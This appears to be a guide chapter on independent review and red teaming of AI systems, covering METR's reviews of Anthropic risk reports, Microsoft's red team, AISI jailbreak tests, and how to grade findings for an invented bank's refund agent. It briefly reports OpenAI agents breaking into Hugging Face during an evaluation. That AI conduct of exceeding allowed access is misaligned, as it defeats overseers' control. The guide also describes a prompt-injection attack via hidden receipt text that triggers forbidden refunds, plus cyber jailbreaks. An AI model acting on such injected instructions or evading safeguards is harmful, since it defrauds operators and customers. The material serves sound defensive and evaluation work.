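| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their work, as METR's own trials with software developers had suggested | Significant | Track other evidence, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time |
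| Anthropic ruled out full automation, but partial automation could also speed up AI progress dramatically | Significant | No specific repair |
| Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research, without arguing for it | Significant | Make the argument explicit and support it with evidence |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged answers that implied low risk | Minor | Use neutral wording |
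| Anthropic questioned the five people whose first answers implied higher risk, which may have put pressure on them | Minor | No specific repair |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" | Significant | METR expected a correction |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | METR expected a correction |

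Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. This did not reverse the result, but a reader of the report could not have known about it. METR discovered the discrepancy because Anthropic answered its questions and gave it unpublished material.

METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that the model was automating any key field of research.

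This was a reasonable way to judge the risk in May, but evidence from months of public use could not have supported a decision to release the model. For a release decision, reviewers need to finish before the launch and rely on evidence that exists by then. The review also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

### What the review changed

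METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed Anthropic would make the two corrections at the bottom of the table. METR advises readers to use the first. The corrections would describe the survey more accurately but would not fix its weaknesses.

METR (2026) had used the same approach in March for a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version that it received on 3 March. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because a reader who sees only the second cannot tell what the reviewers had to ask for.

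By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for the automation of AI research, as well as its rules on redactions and the review of risk reports. METR then reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

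METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was much better supported. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can be right that a system is not yet dangerous and still be late in recognising that it needs closer attention.

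The reviewers drew on a wider investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined internal benchmark scores, data on algorithmic efficiency and about 15 interviews with staff. This was much closer to the evidence METR had asked for in May than a survey of 16 people. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.) METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, but acknowledged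 significant uncertainty.

Outsiders can check little of this work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them from the public, but readers must then rely on METR's judgement. METR was at least able to disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and did.

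### Comparing an internal reviewer with an outside one

Anthropic has also had its own staff review a safety argument. In 2025 it wrote a trial report on the risk that its models would take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and rated this risk as very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one.

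According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both review teams saw evidence beyond the report itself and endorsed its assessment of the risk, but they doubted some of its arguments and evidence and suggested improvements. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern, and they thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They also say that the drafting and reviews led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen and to change how it trains models, so that the models' written reasoning is more faithful and easier to monitor.

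Their summary does not separate the two teams' doubts, so we can't tell from it whether either was stricter. The clearest difference between the teams is their relationship to Anthropic. Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed their own employer's report, much as a second line does at a bank. They could know the company's systems well, but they were judging a document that their employer wanted to publish. METR was outside the company and received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could compare what the public would see with the full text. But it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

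If two review teams rely on the same company's information, an error in it could mislead both, so two favourable reviews are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, the bank's validators and an outside consultant might both rely on the product team's test results. The bank would learn more by giving the consultant access to the agent and asking for new tests.

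## How to organise independent red teaming

Red teaming tests the system against deliberate attacks, which validation on ordinary requests leaves out. It needs its own plan because the testers are trying to cause trouble, and an attempt could do real damage.

### Planning the exercise

Testers should start from the harms that matter and then look for ways to cause them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on red teaming at Microsoft, recommends this order because it makes the findings more likely to reflect real risks. For the invented bank's refund agent, the worst harms might be paying fraudsters and showing one customer's data to another. The list should also include harms that can occur when nobody is attacking the system. Microsoft's testers have posed as distressed users of a chatbot, and the bank's could pose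 as a customer who can't pay the rent. The second line should own the list, and the product team should be able to add harms but not remove them.

The bank and its red team then agree rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, how, and when they must stop. The rules might limit the testers to dummy accounts, cap the money they can move at $500, name an employee who can halt the test at any hour, and require an immediate report if they see a real customer's data. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should copy the mutual accountability of older cybersecurity practice. Under this arrangement, the red team must demonstrate a weakness and make a fair case for how much it matters, and the host organisation must work with the team to fix it.

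Written rules won't restrain an automated attacker. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then put strict controls on its training and evaluations. The bank should likewise run automated attacks on a copy of the agent that has no connection to real accounts.

The team needs a security tester, speakers of the customers' main languages, and someone who has investigated refund fraud. Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on outside experts in several operations because they could not judge specialised output themselves, and neither could a language model. They also warn that testers may see a lot of disturbing material and need to be able to step away from it.

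Next, the bank decides which version of the agent to test and records it. It can copy the agent's entry from the inventory and add the agent's filters. The team should attack the agent both without its filters, to learn how much the bank depends on them, and with them, to learn what a fraudster would face on the first day.

The time given to a red team should reflect what an attacker could gain. If the bank limits each refund to $50 but not the number of refunds, a fraudster could profitably spend two weeks looking for one reliable trick. A red team with only two days would then be a weaker opponent than the fraudster the bank expects to face.

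Testers should log every attempt, including failures, with the time, the version, the goal, the exact input, the response and any action the agent took. They should also repeat each success, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times. If an attack on the refund agent works in 3 of 50 tries, a fraudster can still use it, but an engineer who tries it once has a 94% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

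The team records the version tested, the steps, the number of attempts and successes, and the harm that followed. Before the team hands over these notes, a colleague who took no part in the attack should reproduce it from them. Because the notes describe a working attack, only the people who will repair, grade or retest the weakness should receive them.

### Choosing who attacks

Five kinds of tester can do this work, and each is weak somewhere.

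| Testers | Independence | Knowledge | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product team's own | Low, because they want the launch | Best on the system, but with the builders' blind spots | Low | Every release, mostly for faults the team can already imagine |
| A central internal team | Moderate, depending on its reporting line and pay | Strong on attacks, but must learn each product | Steady salaries, and a queue | The riskiest products |
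| Contracted experts | Higher, though the client pays and may set the scope | Deep in one field, thin on the system | High per day | Narrow and deep |
| A public bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports | High within the published rules | Very mixed | Payment only for valid reports, plus staff to sort them | Wide but uneven |
| Automated attackers | That of whoever runs them | Known attacks and variations on them | Low per attempt once built | Very many attempts, but poor at noticing new kinds of harm |

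Bug bounties can attract many researchers. Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 per report across all the company's products, not just AI. But researchers who find nothing usually don't say how long they looked, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of safety.

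If a developer also uses automated attackers to train the model, the model may learn to resist those particular attackers. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping some attackers out of training. In one set of jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its refusals), half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

The bank could have the product team test every change to the refund agent. Before launch, the bank's own red team could run a two-week exercise, with a contracted fraud specialist joining for part of it. Automated attacks would be useful for repeating old attempts with little effort. A bounty makes sense only on a test copy, since a bounty on the live agent would invite strangers to steal refunds.

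### Microsoft's red team, 2018 to 2026

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. According to a Microsoft feature on the team's origins, its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, brought together cybersecurity experts, while other researchers at the company separately studied AI's social harms. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. The red team only looked for risks. Product teams had to fix them, and other teams ran the standard safety benchmarks.

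This division kept the testers from judging their own fixes. But Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whom the team reported to or whether it could delay a release, so readers cannot tell from the paper how independent the team was.

They found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks tended to combine weaknesses in several parts of a product. In one case the fault was in an outdated component of a video-processing application, not in the AI model. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. A bank that tested only its vendor's language model would miss such faults.

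The volume of work also made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built a tool to generate attacks and score the results. People still had to choose which risks mattered and recognise new kinds of harm. These lessons are plausible, but they come from the team's own account and five cases it picked. The paper does not report how many operations found a serious weakness or how many weaknesses the product teams fixed.

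The team has since grown. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). But in the year to June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through the company's pre-release reviews. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the central team can evidently attack only a small share of what Microsoft releases. Product teams do much of the remaining testing. For example, Microsoft's AI division built its own platform for safety tests after launching its first image model.

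Microsoft also relies more on outsiders. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise it needs. Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. In July 2026 it announced an alliance of outside specialists and gave money to 18 university laboratories. The gifts have no conditions, so the laboratories can choose their own research. NYU (2026) announced a gift of $25,000, which is enough to support some research but hardly enough for sustained testing of a product.

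### What developers disclose

In a system card, a developer describes a system and its safety tests. A model card does the same for a model alone. Recent disclosures from OpenAI and Microsoft differ a good deal in what a reader can check.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes outside criticism in unusual detail. Anyone can download and alter these two models, so OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a well-resourced attacker might achieve. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received a draft paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour question session.

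OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. These included 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, but only 2 of the other 10. OpenAI also explained why it declined the other three urgent ones, so readers can judge those decisions.

| System | Who tested | What they tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | OpenAI and SecureBio, with three outside reviewers of the method | A version retrained to be dangerous | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and cybersecurity |
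| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Automated attackers, plus internal and outside testers | For jailbreaks, the model without its production safeguards | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals, and success rates by number of attacks |
| MAI-Image-2 (Microsoft, spring 2026) | Microsoft's AI division and central evaluators | The image model with its safety filters | "A very small number" of potentially harmful images among more than 2,000 |
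| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft, June 2026) | The team that developed it, after a separate review team and the AI Red Team had identified the main risks | An agent that sends emails and manages calendars | "A higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other failures |

OpenAI's figures are more useful than Microsoft's descriptions. Microsoft says Cowork's resistance was higher but not what it was higher than, and Cowork's builders ran the reported tests themselves. Microsoft's account of the first image model is better because it describes testing the model without filters, adding them and testing again.

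OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier models, so part of Astra's lead over those models comes from how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are expected.

Results also depend on the unit of measurement. Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attempts to plant malicious instructions in material it reads, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, but this is an average per query. If a fraudster's attempts were independent and each had a 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. For some jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands every attack within a given budget. This measure is closer to the bank's problem because a fraudster needs only one success.

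### What success and failure prove

One reproducible attack proves that the tested version has a weakness, but it does not show how many others exist or how soon a criminal would find this one. A report that the testers found nothing is much harder to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because red teamers' attempts are not a random sample.

The value of a failed campaign depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose a skilled team would need 40 hours on average to find a certain kind of weakness, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance *m* that it misses the weakness in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/40). If the bank thought beforehand that the weakness was as likely to exist as not, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it exists after a failed campaign:

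0.5*m* / (0.5*m* + 0.5) = *m* / (1 + *m*)

| Failed campaign | Chance of missing the weakness | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, skilled team | 78% | 44% |
| 40 hours, skilled team | 37% | 27% |
| 120 hours, skilled team | 5% | 5% |
| 120 hours, a team that would need 400 on average | 74% | 43% |

The bank learns about as much from the weaker team's 120 hours as from ten hours of the skilled team's work. Poor access also reduces what it learns per hour, because testers work more slowly when they can't see the agent's instructions or error messages. Nobody knows the true averages, so the bank shouldn't treat these percentages as measurements. It can still ask for the testers' hours, experience and access, and for the log of their attempts. Without this information, it should barely change its mind after a clean result.

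Reporting the effort behind a successful attack also makes the result easier to judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A novice might take far longer than these experts, but a serious attacker could put in six hours.

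### When a change voids the result

After AISI reported the jailbreak, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times. AISI tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it from confirming how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness AISI found in the earlier version, but no independent retest of the version it meant to release was completed, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

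Testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, gives some reason to doubt that one repair is enough. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release. OpenAI reproduced and countered those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If each round of testing still finds such jailbreaks after the previous round's repairs, the developer has blocked individual attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

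*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement reflects Astra and its new training methods, so it can't replace a missing retest of an earlier model.

A result for one configuration of a model may also not hold for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computation for each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk. Reusing results in this way is a reasonable way to save effort if someone independent agrees on which tests need repeating.

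Newer models can make a comparison out of date. SecureBio found that OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss model generally did better on biological tasks than a version of DeepSeek R1, the strongest freely downloadable model it knew of at the time. Two newer models then caught up, and OpenAI used its own follow-up tests to argue that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what freely downloadable models could do. SecureBio's measurements were still valid, but the conclusion about the release now depended on OpenAI's tests.

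If the bank gives the refund agent a new language model, it should treat the whole red-team result as void. After a smaller change, such as a new filter, the team could repeat every attack that has worked before, then spend a few days on new attacks against the changed part. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, and warn that repairs can introduce new risks. The bank should stop changing the agent before the last round of attacks, so that the final repairs are tested before release.

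### Signs of red teaming for show

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every AI risk verges on "security theater", protection that is mostly for appearance. An organisation can end up with such protection without intending to deceive anyone, for instance because the project ran late and the testers got whatever time was left.

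Late access is the easiest sign to check. If the red team received the agent on Wednesday and the launch was on Friday, the bank had not planned time to fix anything serious. A reviewer can compare the date the team got full access with the date the bank committed to the launch. The commitment often comes before the launch itself, because the bank may already have told its customers.

The scope may also be so narrow that the testers can only find what the builders already know. At the bank, the product team might exclude the payment software because another department runs it, even though money leaves the bank through that software. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the malicious requests in AISI's test of GPT-5.5 came from OpenAI. This mattered little because AISI succeeded on all of them, but if it had failed, the result would have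 covered only the requests OpenAI chose. The red team's report should list what the team was not allowed to attack and who decided that.

If the bank marks weaknesses as repaired but the log contains no later attempts to exploit them, the bank never retested them. This may be because its contract pays an outside team for only one round, so the bank should buy the second round at the start.

Finally, the report may have no named recipient. If it goes to a shared mailbox or a large meeting, everyone may assume that somebody else will act. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which concerns red teaming of corporate strategy, recommends that an independent board committee commission the work and receive the findings directly, with management's response in a separate document. For the bank's agent, the chief risk officer could receive the full report and the board's risk committee only the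 serious findings, since the committee doesn't need to read about every faulty refund. The head of customer-service products could respond to both documents but not edit them.

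## How to write and grade a finding

People who receive a red team's notes on how an attack works also need to know which rule the system broke, who must repair it and how soon. A finding puts all of this in one record. Suppose the invented bank's red team hid an instruction in a receipt and uploaded the receipt to the refund agent, which then paid a $40 refund that the bank's rules forbid. The team made 400 attempts on dummy accounts and got 12 refunds totalling $480, just within the $500 limit in the rules of engagement.

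### The parts of a finding

| Part | What to record | The refund finding |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What happened, and in which version | Hidden text in an uploaded receipt made the agent pay a forbidden refund in 12 of 400 attempts |
| Standard | The rule or claim that the system breached | The bank pays refunds only for purchases in its records |
| Cause | Why it happened | The language model treats text in customers' documents as instructions |
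| Consequence | The harm that could follow | Fraudsters could collect up to $50 a time, the most that the payment software allows |
| Evidence | What another person would need to check it | The log of all 400 attempts, and a colleague's reproduction of the attack |
| Owner | One named person | The head of customer-service products |
| Deadline | A date that follows from the grade | 90 days |

The observation and the consequence need separate entries because the builders may accept one and dispute the other. They can confirm in the log that the agent paid 12 refunds, but people can reasonably disagree about how many fraudsters will try the trick.

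If the red team names no standard in the finding, the owner can reply that the agent works as designed. The red team had to rely on the refund rules here, because the validators' plan defined a harmful refund as one of more than $50 and so would not have supported the finding.

The cause is usually the hardest part of a finding to get right. Red teamers see what the agent did but may have to guess why. If they blame the wording of one receipt, the engineers may block only that wording. Reviewers should label the cause as a guess until the engineers confirm it. Global internal audit standards now require auditors to consider root causes, according to the Belgian branch of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA Belgium).

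### Defects in the system, the evidence and the controls

The red team's attack revealed three defects. The agent follows instructions in customers' documents, which is a defect in the system. The product team never tested uploaded documents, so its claim of 98% accuracy does not cover them, and that is a defect in the evidence. The payment software issues refunds without checking for a matching purchase, which is a defect in a control.

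Each defect needs its own finding because each has a different repair and probably a different owner. If the bank recorded them as one finding, the engineers might teach the agent to ignore hidden text and consider the matter settled, even though the payment software would still pay anyone who found another way to trick the agent.

Defects in evidence are hard to grade because nobody knows what harm they hide. Most of METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey concerned defects of this kind. A sensible rule is to grade them by the worst problem they could plausibly hide, but only where the release decision relies on the missing evidence. Otherwise every test nobody ran would block a launch. The owner can often get the grade lowered with little effort by running the missing test.

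In its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, also varied its response by type of defect. If a bank had not shown that it complied with the rules, the ECB could ask for better documentation, more analysis or a change of approach. A bank that clearly broke the rules had to change what it was doing.

### What should raise or lower a grade

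Reviewers can start with the harm to one victim and then ask how many people it could reach. A wrong refund of $50 is a small harm, but the same fault in 50,000 conversations a day adds up to $2.5 million daily.

Validators can estimate the likelihood of an ordinary fault from tests, but the likelihood of an attack depends on what fraudsters decide to do, so ease of exploitation is a better guide. A trick that anyone can copy from a website deserves a higher grade than one that needs a specialist and a week of work, even if both succeed in 3% of attempts.

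Harm that the bank can't undo, such as a stranger reading a customer's medical bills, should also count for more than harm it may be able to reverse, such as a refund paid in error.

An existing safeguard can lower a finding's grade if someone has tested it against the attack the finding describes. It helps to record two grades, one with the safeguard and one without. If an engineer later removes a filter to make the agent faster, the bank will know which findings have become more serious.

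### Grades that compel an action

Tying each grade to an action, as in this scale for the invented bank, leaves people less to argue about than a label like "serious" does.

| Grade | Before release | If customers already use the system | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | No release | Switch off the affected function immediately | Before release or restart |
| High | Release only with limits that the second line has tested | Impose the limits within a day | 30 days |
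| Medium | Release can go ahead | Monitor the fault | 90 days |
| Low | Release can go ahead | Keep a record | The next planned update |

Someone with the right authority must still accept any finding that stays open at release. A drawback of the scale is that managers who want to launch can tell which grade would let them do so and argue for it.

Limits on use matter most when repairs are slow. More than 40% of the repairs the ECB required in its review had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, and only a quarter had deadlines of less than a year. The ECB therefore acted at once when a defect led a bank to hold too little capital, for example by restricting the model or requiring a more conservative calculation.

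### How existing scales compare

The ECB grades findings from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). Inspectors consider the actual or potential impact on the bank's finances, capital, governance and risk control. This scale suits models that calculate capital, but because it measures harm to the bank, an agent that gave thousands of customers slightly wrong advice might get a low grade if the errors cost the bank little.

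Microsoft grades AI vulnerabilities as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. The grade depends mainly on the effect on security and the sensitivity of the data, but also on how easy the vulnerability is to exploit. One category is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that make a model misbehave. Microsoft rates it Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim clicking anything, and Important if the victim has to click.

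The refund attack is a prompt injection, but it fits neither description, because the fraudster uses his own account and steals from the bank. Microsoft also gives no severity rating to harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm or help with biological weapons. It decides only whether such reports are in scope. A company that copied this scale would need another one for these harms, which worry the public most.

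The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) cover how auditors evaluate findings in every kind of audit. PKF South Africa, an accounting firm, reports that the proposed version required auditors to give each finding a rating, ranking or other indication of priority. That wording would let every audit department choose its own scale, so a "high" at one company may be a "medium" at another. The IIA published *Determining Results of Internal Audit Services* (2025) to help auditors judge significance, but it is optional.

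In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can discover it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

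A grade can therefore change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero.

| Scale | What sets the grade | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Impact on the bank | Ease of attack, and most harm to outsiders |
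| Microsoft | Effect on security, sensitivity of data and ease of exploitation | Severity of harmful content |
| IIA (proposed version) | The auditor's judgement of priority | A common scale |
| Anthropic (draft) | What an attacker gains, and how soon | Faults that need no attacker, and harms outside cybersecurity |

None of these scales would work for the refund agent without changes. The bank could take factors from Microsoft and Anthropic, but it would have to add one for harm to customers in ordinary use.

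### The ECB's review in numbers

The ECB's review covered 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and produced more than 5,800 findings. About 30% were high severity (F3 or F4).

| What the inspectors examined | How often they raised at least one F3 or F4 finding |
|---|---|
| Retail and small-business loans: chance of default | 67% of investigations |
| Retail and small-business loans: loss after a default | 95% of investigations that covered it |
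| Loans with few past defaults | 96% of investigations |
| Market risk: estimates of large trading losses | About 60% of investigations |
| Market risk: defaults and rating changes | Just over 80% of banks with such models |
| Counterparty risk: validation and governance | 60% of investigations |

Outside inspectors often found severe defects, including in validation itself, even though banks were already using these models, with supervisors' permission, to calculate their capital. But the ECB had chosen the most important credit models, and it attributes some findings to unclear rules and to earlier differences between countries. The figures therefore don't show how often an average model has a severe defect.

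The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their internal models, but 74% of its 253 decisions included at least one limit on a model. It estimated that these limits, together with the model changes it approved, would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets (the figure used to set their minimum capital) by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the models covered.

### Grading the refund finding

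The red team succeeded in 12 of 400 attempts, or 3%. To allow for luck in the sample, the bank can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. With *p* = 0.03, *n* = 400 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives (0.0348 ± 0.0174)/1.0096, or about 1.7% to 5.2%. If fraudsters make 20 such attempts a day, or 7,300 a year, a 3% success rate would give them about 219 improper refunds a year, with a range of roughly 124 to 380.

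The range covers only random variation in the test. The figure of 20 attempts a day is a guess, and the result is much more sensitive to it than to the success rate.

| Situation | Improper refunds a year | Possible yearly loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 limit, 20 attempts a day | 219 (124 to 380) | Up to about $11,000 ($6,200 to $19,000) | Medium |
| $50 limit, but the attack spreads to 2,000 attempts a day | 21,900 (12,400 to 38,000) | Up to about $1.1 million ($620,000 to $1.9 million) | High |
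| No limit on refunds, 20 attempts a day | 219 (124 to 380) | About $1.1 million at $5,000 each, with no maximum | Critical |

In the first case the loss is small, and the attacker's text can't change the limit because it is set in the payment software. Medium is a fair grade, but it may soon be too low, because a fraudster who earns up to $1.50 per attempt on average has a good reason to automate the attack. The bank should state in the finding that the grade rises to high if its logs show more than 200 receipts with hidden text in a day.

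The other two cases could cost about the same in a year, but they should get different grades. If the attack spreads, the bank loses up to $3,000 a day and can stop the attack within a few days of noticing it. Without a refund limit, the bank could lose far more in a single payment before anyone notices. The agent should not go live until the payment software enforces a limit.

Whatever the grade, the bank needs a retest before it can treat the fault as repaired.

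### Why likelihood misleads for rare catastrophes

Many organisations grade a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. With scores from 1 to 5, a rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 and a frequent nuisance scores 5 × 1, so both get a 5. Using real probabilities avoids this problem, but the bank seldom has them for events that have never happened.

Suppose the agent could, through an unlikely series of errors, release every customer's records at a cost of $500 million. If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $50,000, well above the $11,000 for the refund attack. If it is one in a million, the expected loss is $500, and the leak ranks below the refund attack. The validators can't distinguish between these two probabilities with only 3,000 clean conversations. The ranking therefore depends on a guess, and the people who most want to launch may be the ones making it.

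An average also hides the difference between losses that a bank can absorb and a loss that would close it. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring system for AI risks, tries to deal with extreme outcomes by adding layers, including computer simulations of rare events, to the usual product of likelihood and impact. This may help people see how much the answer depends on their assumptions, but it can't supply the missing data.

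For catastrophic harms, it is safer to base the grade on the worst credible outcome and lower it only when a tested control blocks the path to that outcome. Anthropic's draft similarly allows reviewers to raise a jailbreak's grade because of a single dangerous result, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

An imaginative reviewer can connect almost any bug to a catastrophe. If half the findings were graded critical, managers would soon stop taking the word seriously. Reviewers should therefore have to write out each step from the bug to the catastrophe and demonstrate as much of that path as they safely can.

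### How medium findings can add up

The refund finding is medium on its own. Suppose reviewers have also recorded two other findings. The agent's login has permission to change any customer's payout account, though no feature uses that permission, and when a payout account changes, the bank sends the confirmation only to the new contact details. Each of these looks medium because nobody has a way to exploit it.

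Together they could let a fraudster use hidden text to redirect a stranger's money without the stranger hearing about it. The reviewers should record this as a separate, critical finding and link it to the other three. Microsoft has a comparable rule for Windows. If a flaw can combine with the software's intended behaviour to produce a worse class of attack, the company grades the flaw at that worse class.

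This doesn't mean the bank should turn every three medium findings into a critical one. *Severity over quantity* (Beyer and Kund, 2026) studied ECB inspections of credit models at 50 banks from 2014 to 2020. The average bank had about 86 open findings at a time, of which fewer than seven were F4. Only the number of F4 findings was significantly associated with the extra capital burden that supervisors imposed. Lower-grade findings had no significant effect, alone or in combination with F3 and F4 findings.

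The study is useful evidence against counting findings, but less useful for judging chains of attack. Supervisors chose both the grades and the capital measures, so some link between them was almost inevitable. Credit models also don't face an opponent who looks for ways to combine their faults. At the bank, someone from the red team should read all the open findings together before each release and ask what an attacker could do by combining several of them.

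### Who sets the grade when the builders disagree

In June 2026 a dispute over how severe a finding was took a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

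In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak minor. It reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

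Anthropic points out that the two sides had no agreed scale. Its comparison with other models is relevant evidence, but the company had a product to defend. Its draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, makes the same comparison the first test. This may be the right test, but a developer shouldn't be the only one applying it to its own model.

At the bank, the second-line reviewer should set the grade. The product team can add written objections and new evidence, but the grade should stand until the dispute is decided. The chief risk officer could decide it and give written reasons within five working days. If an objection alone could suspend a grade, the product team would have an incentive to object to every critical finding in launch week.

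Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise the calculated grade but never to lower it. This protects against pressure, but it is too rigid if the original evidence was wrong. The bank could allow a reduction when there is new evidence and a second reviewer, from outside the project, agrees.

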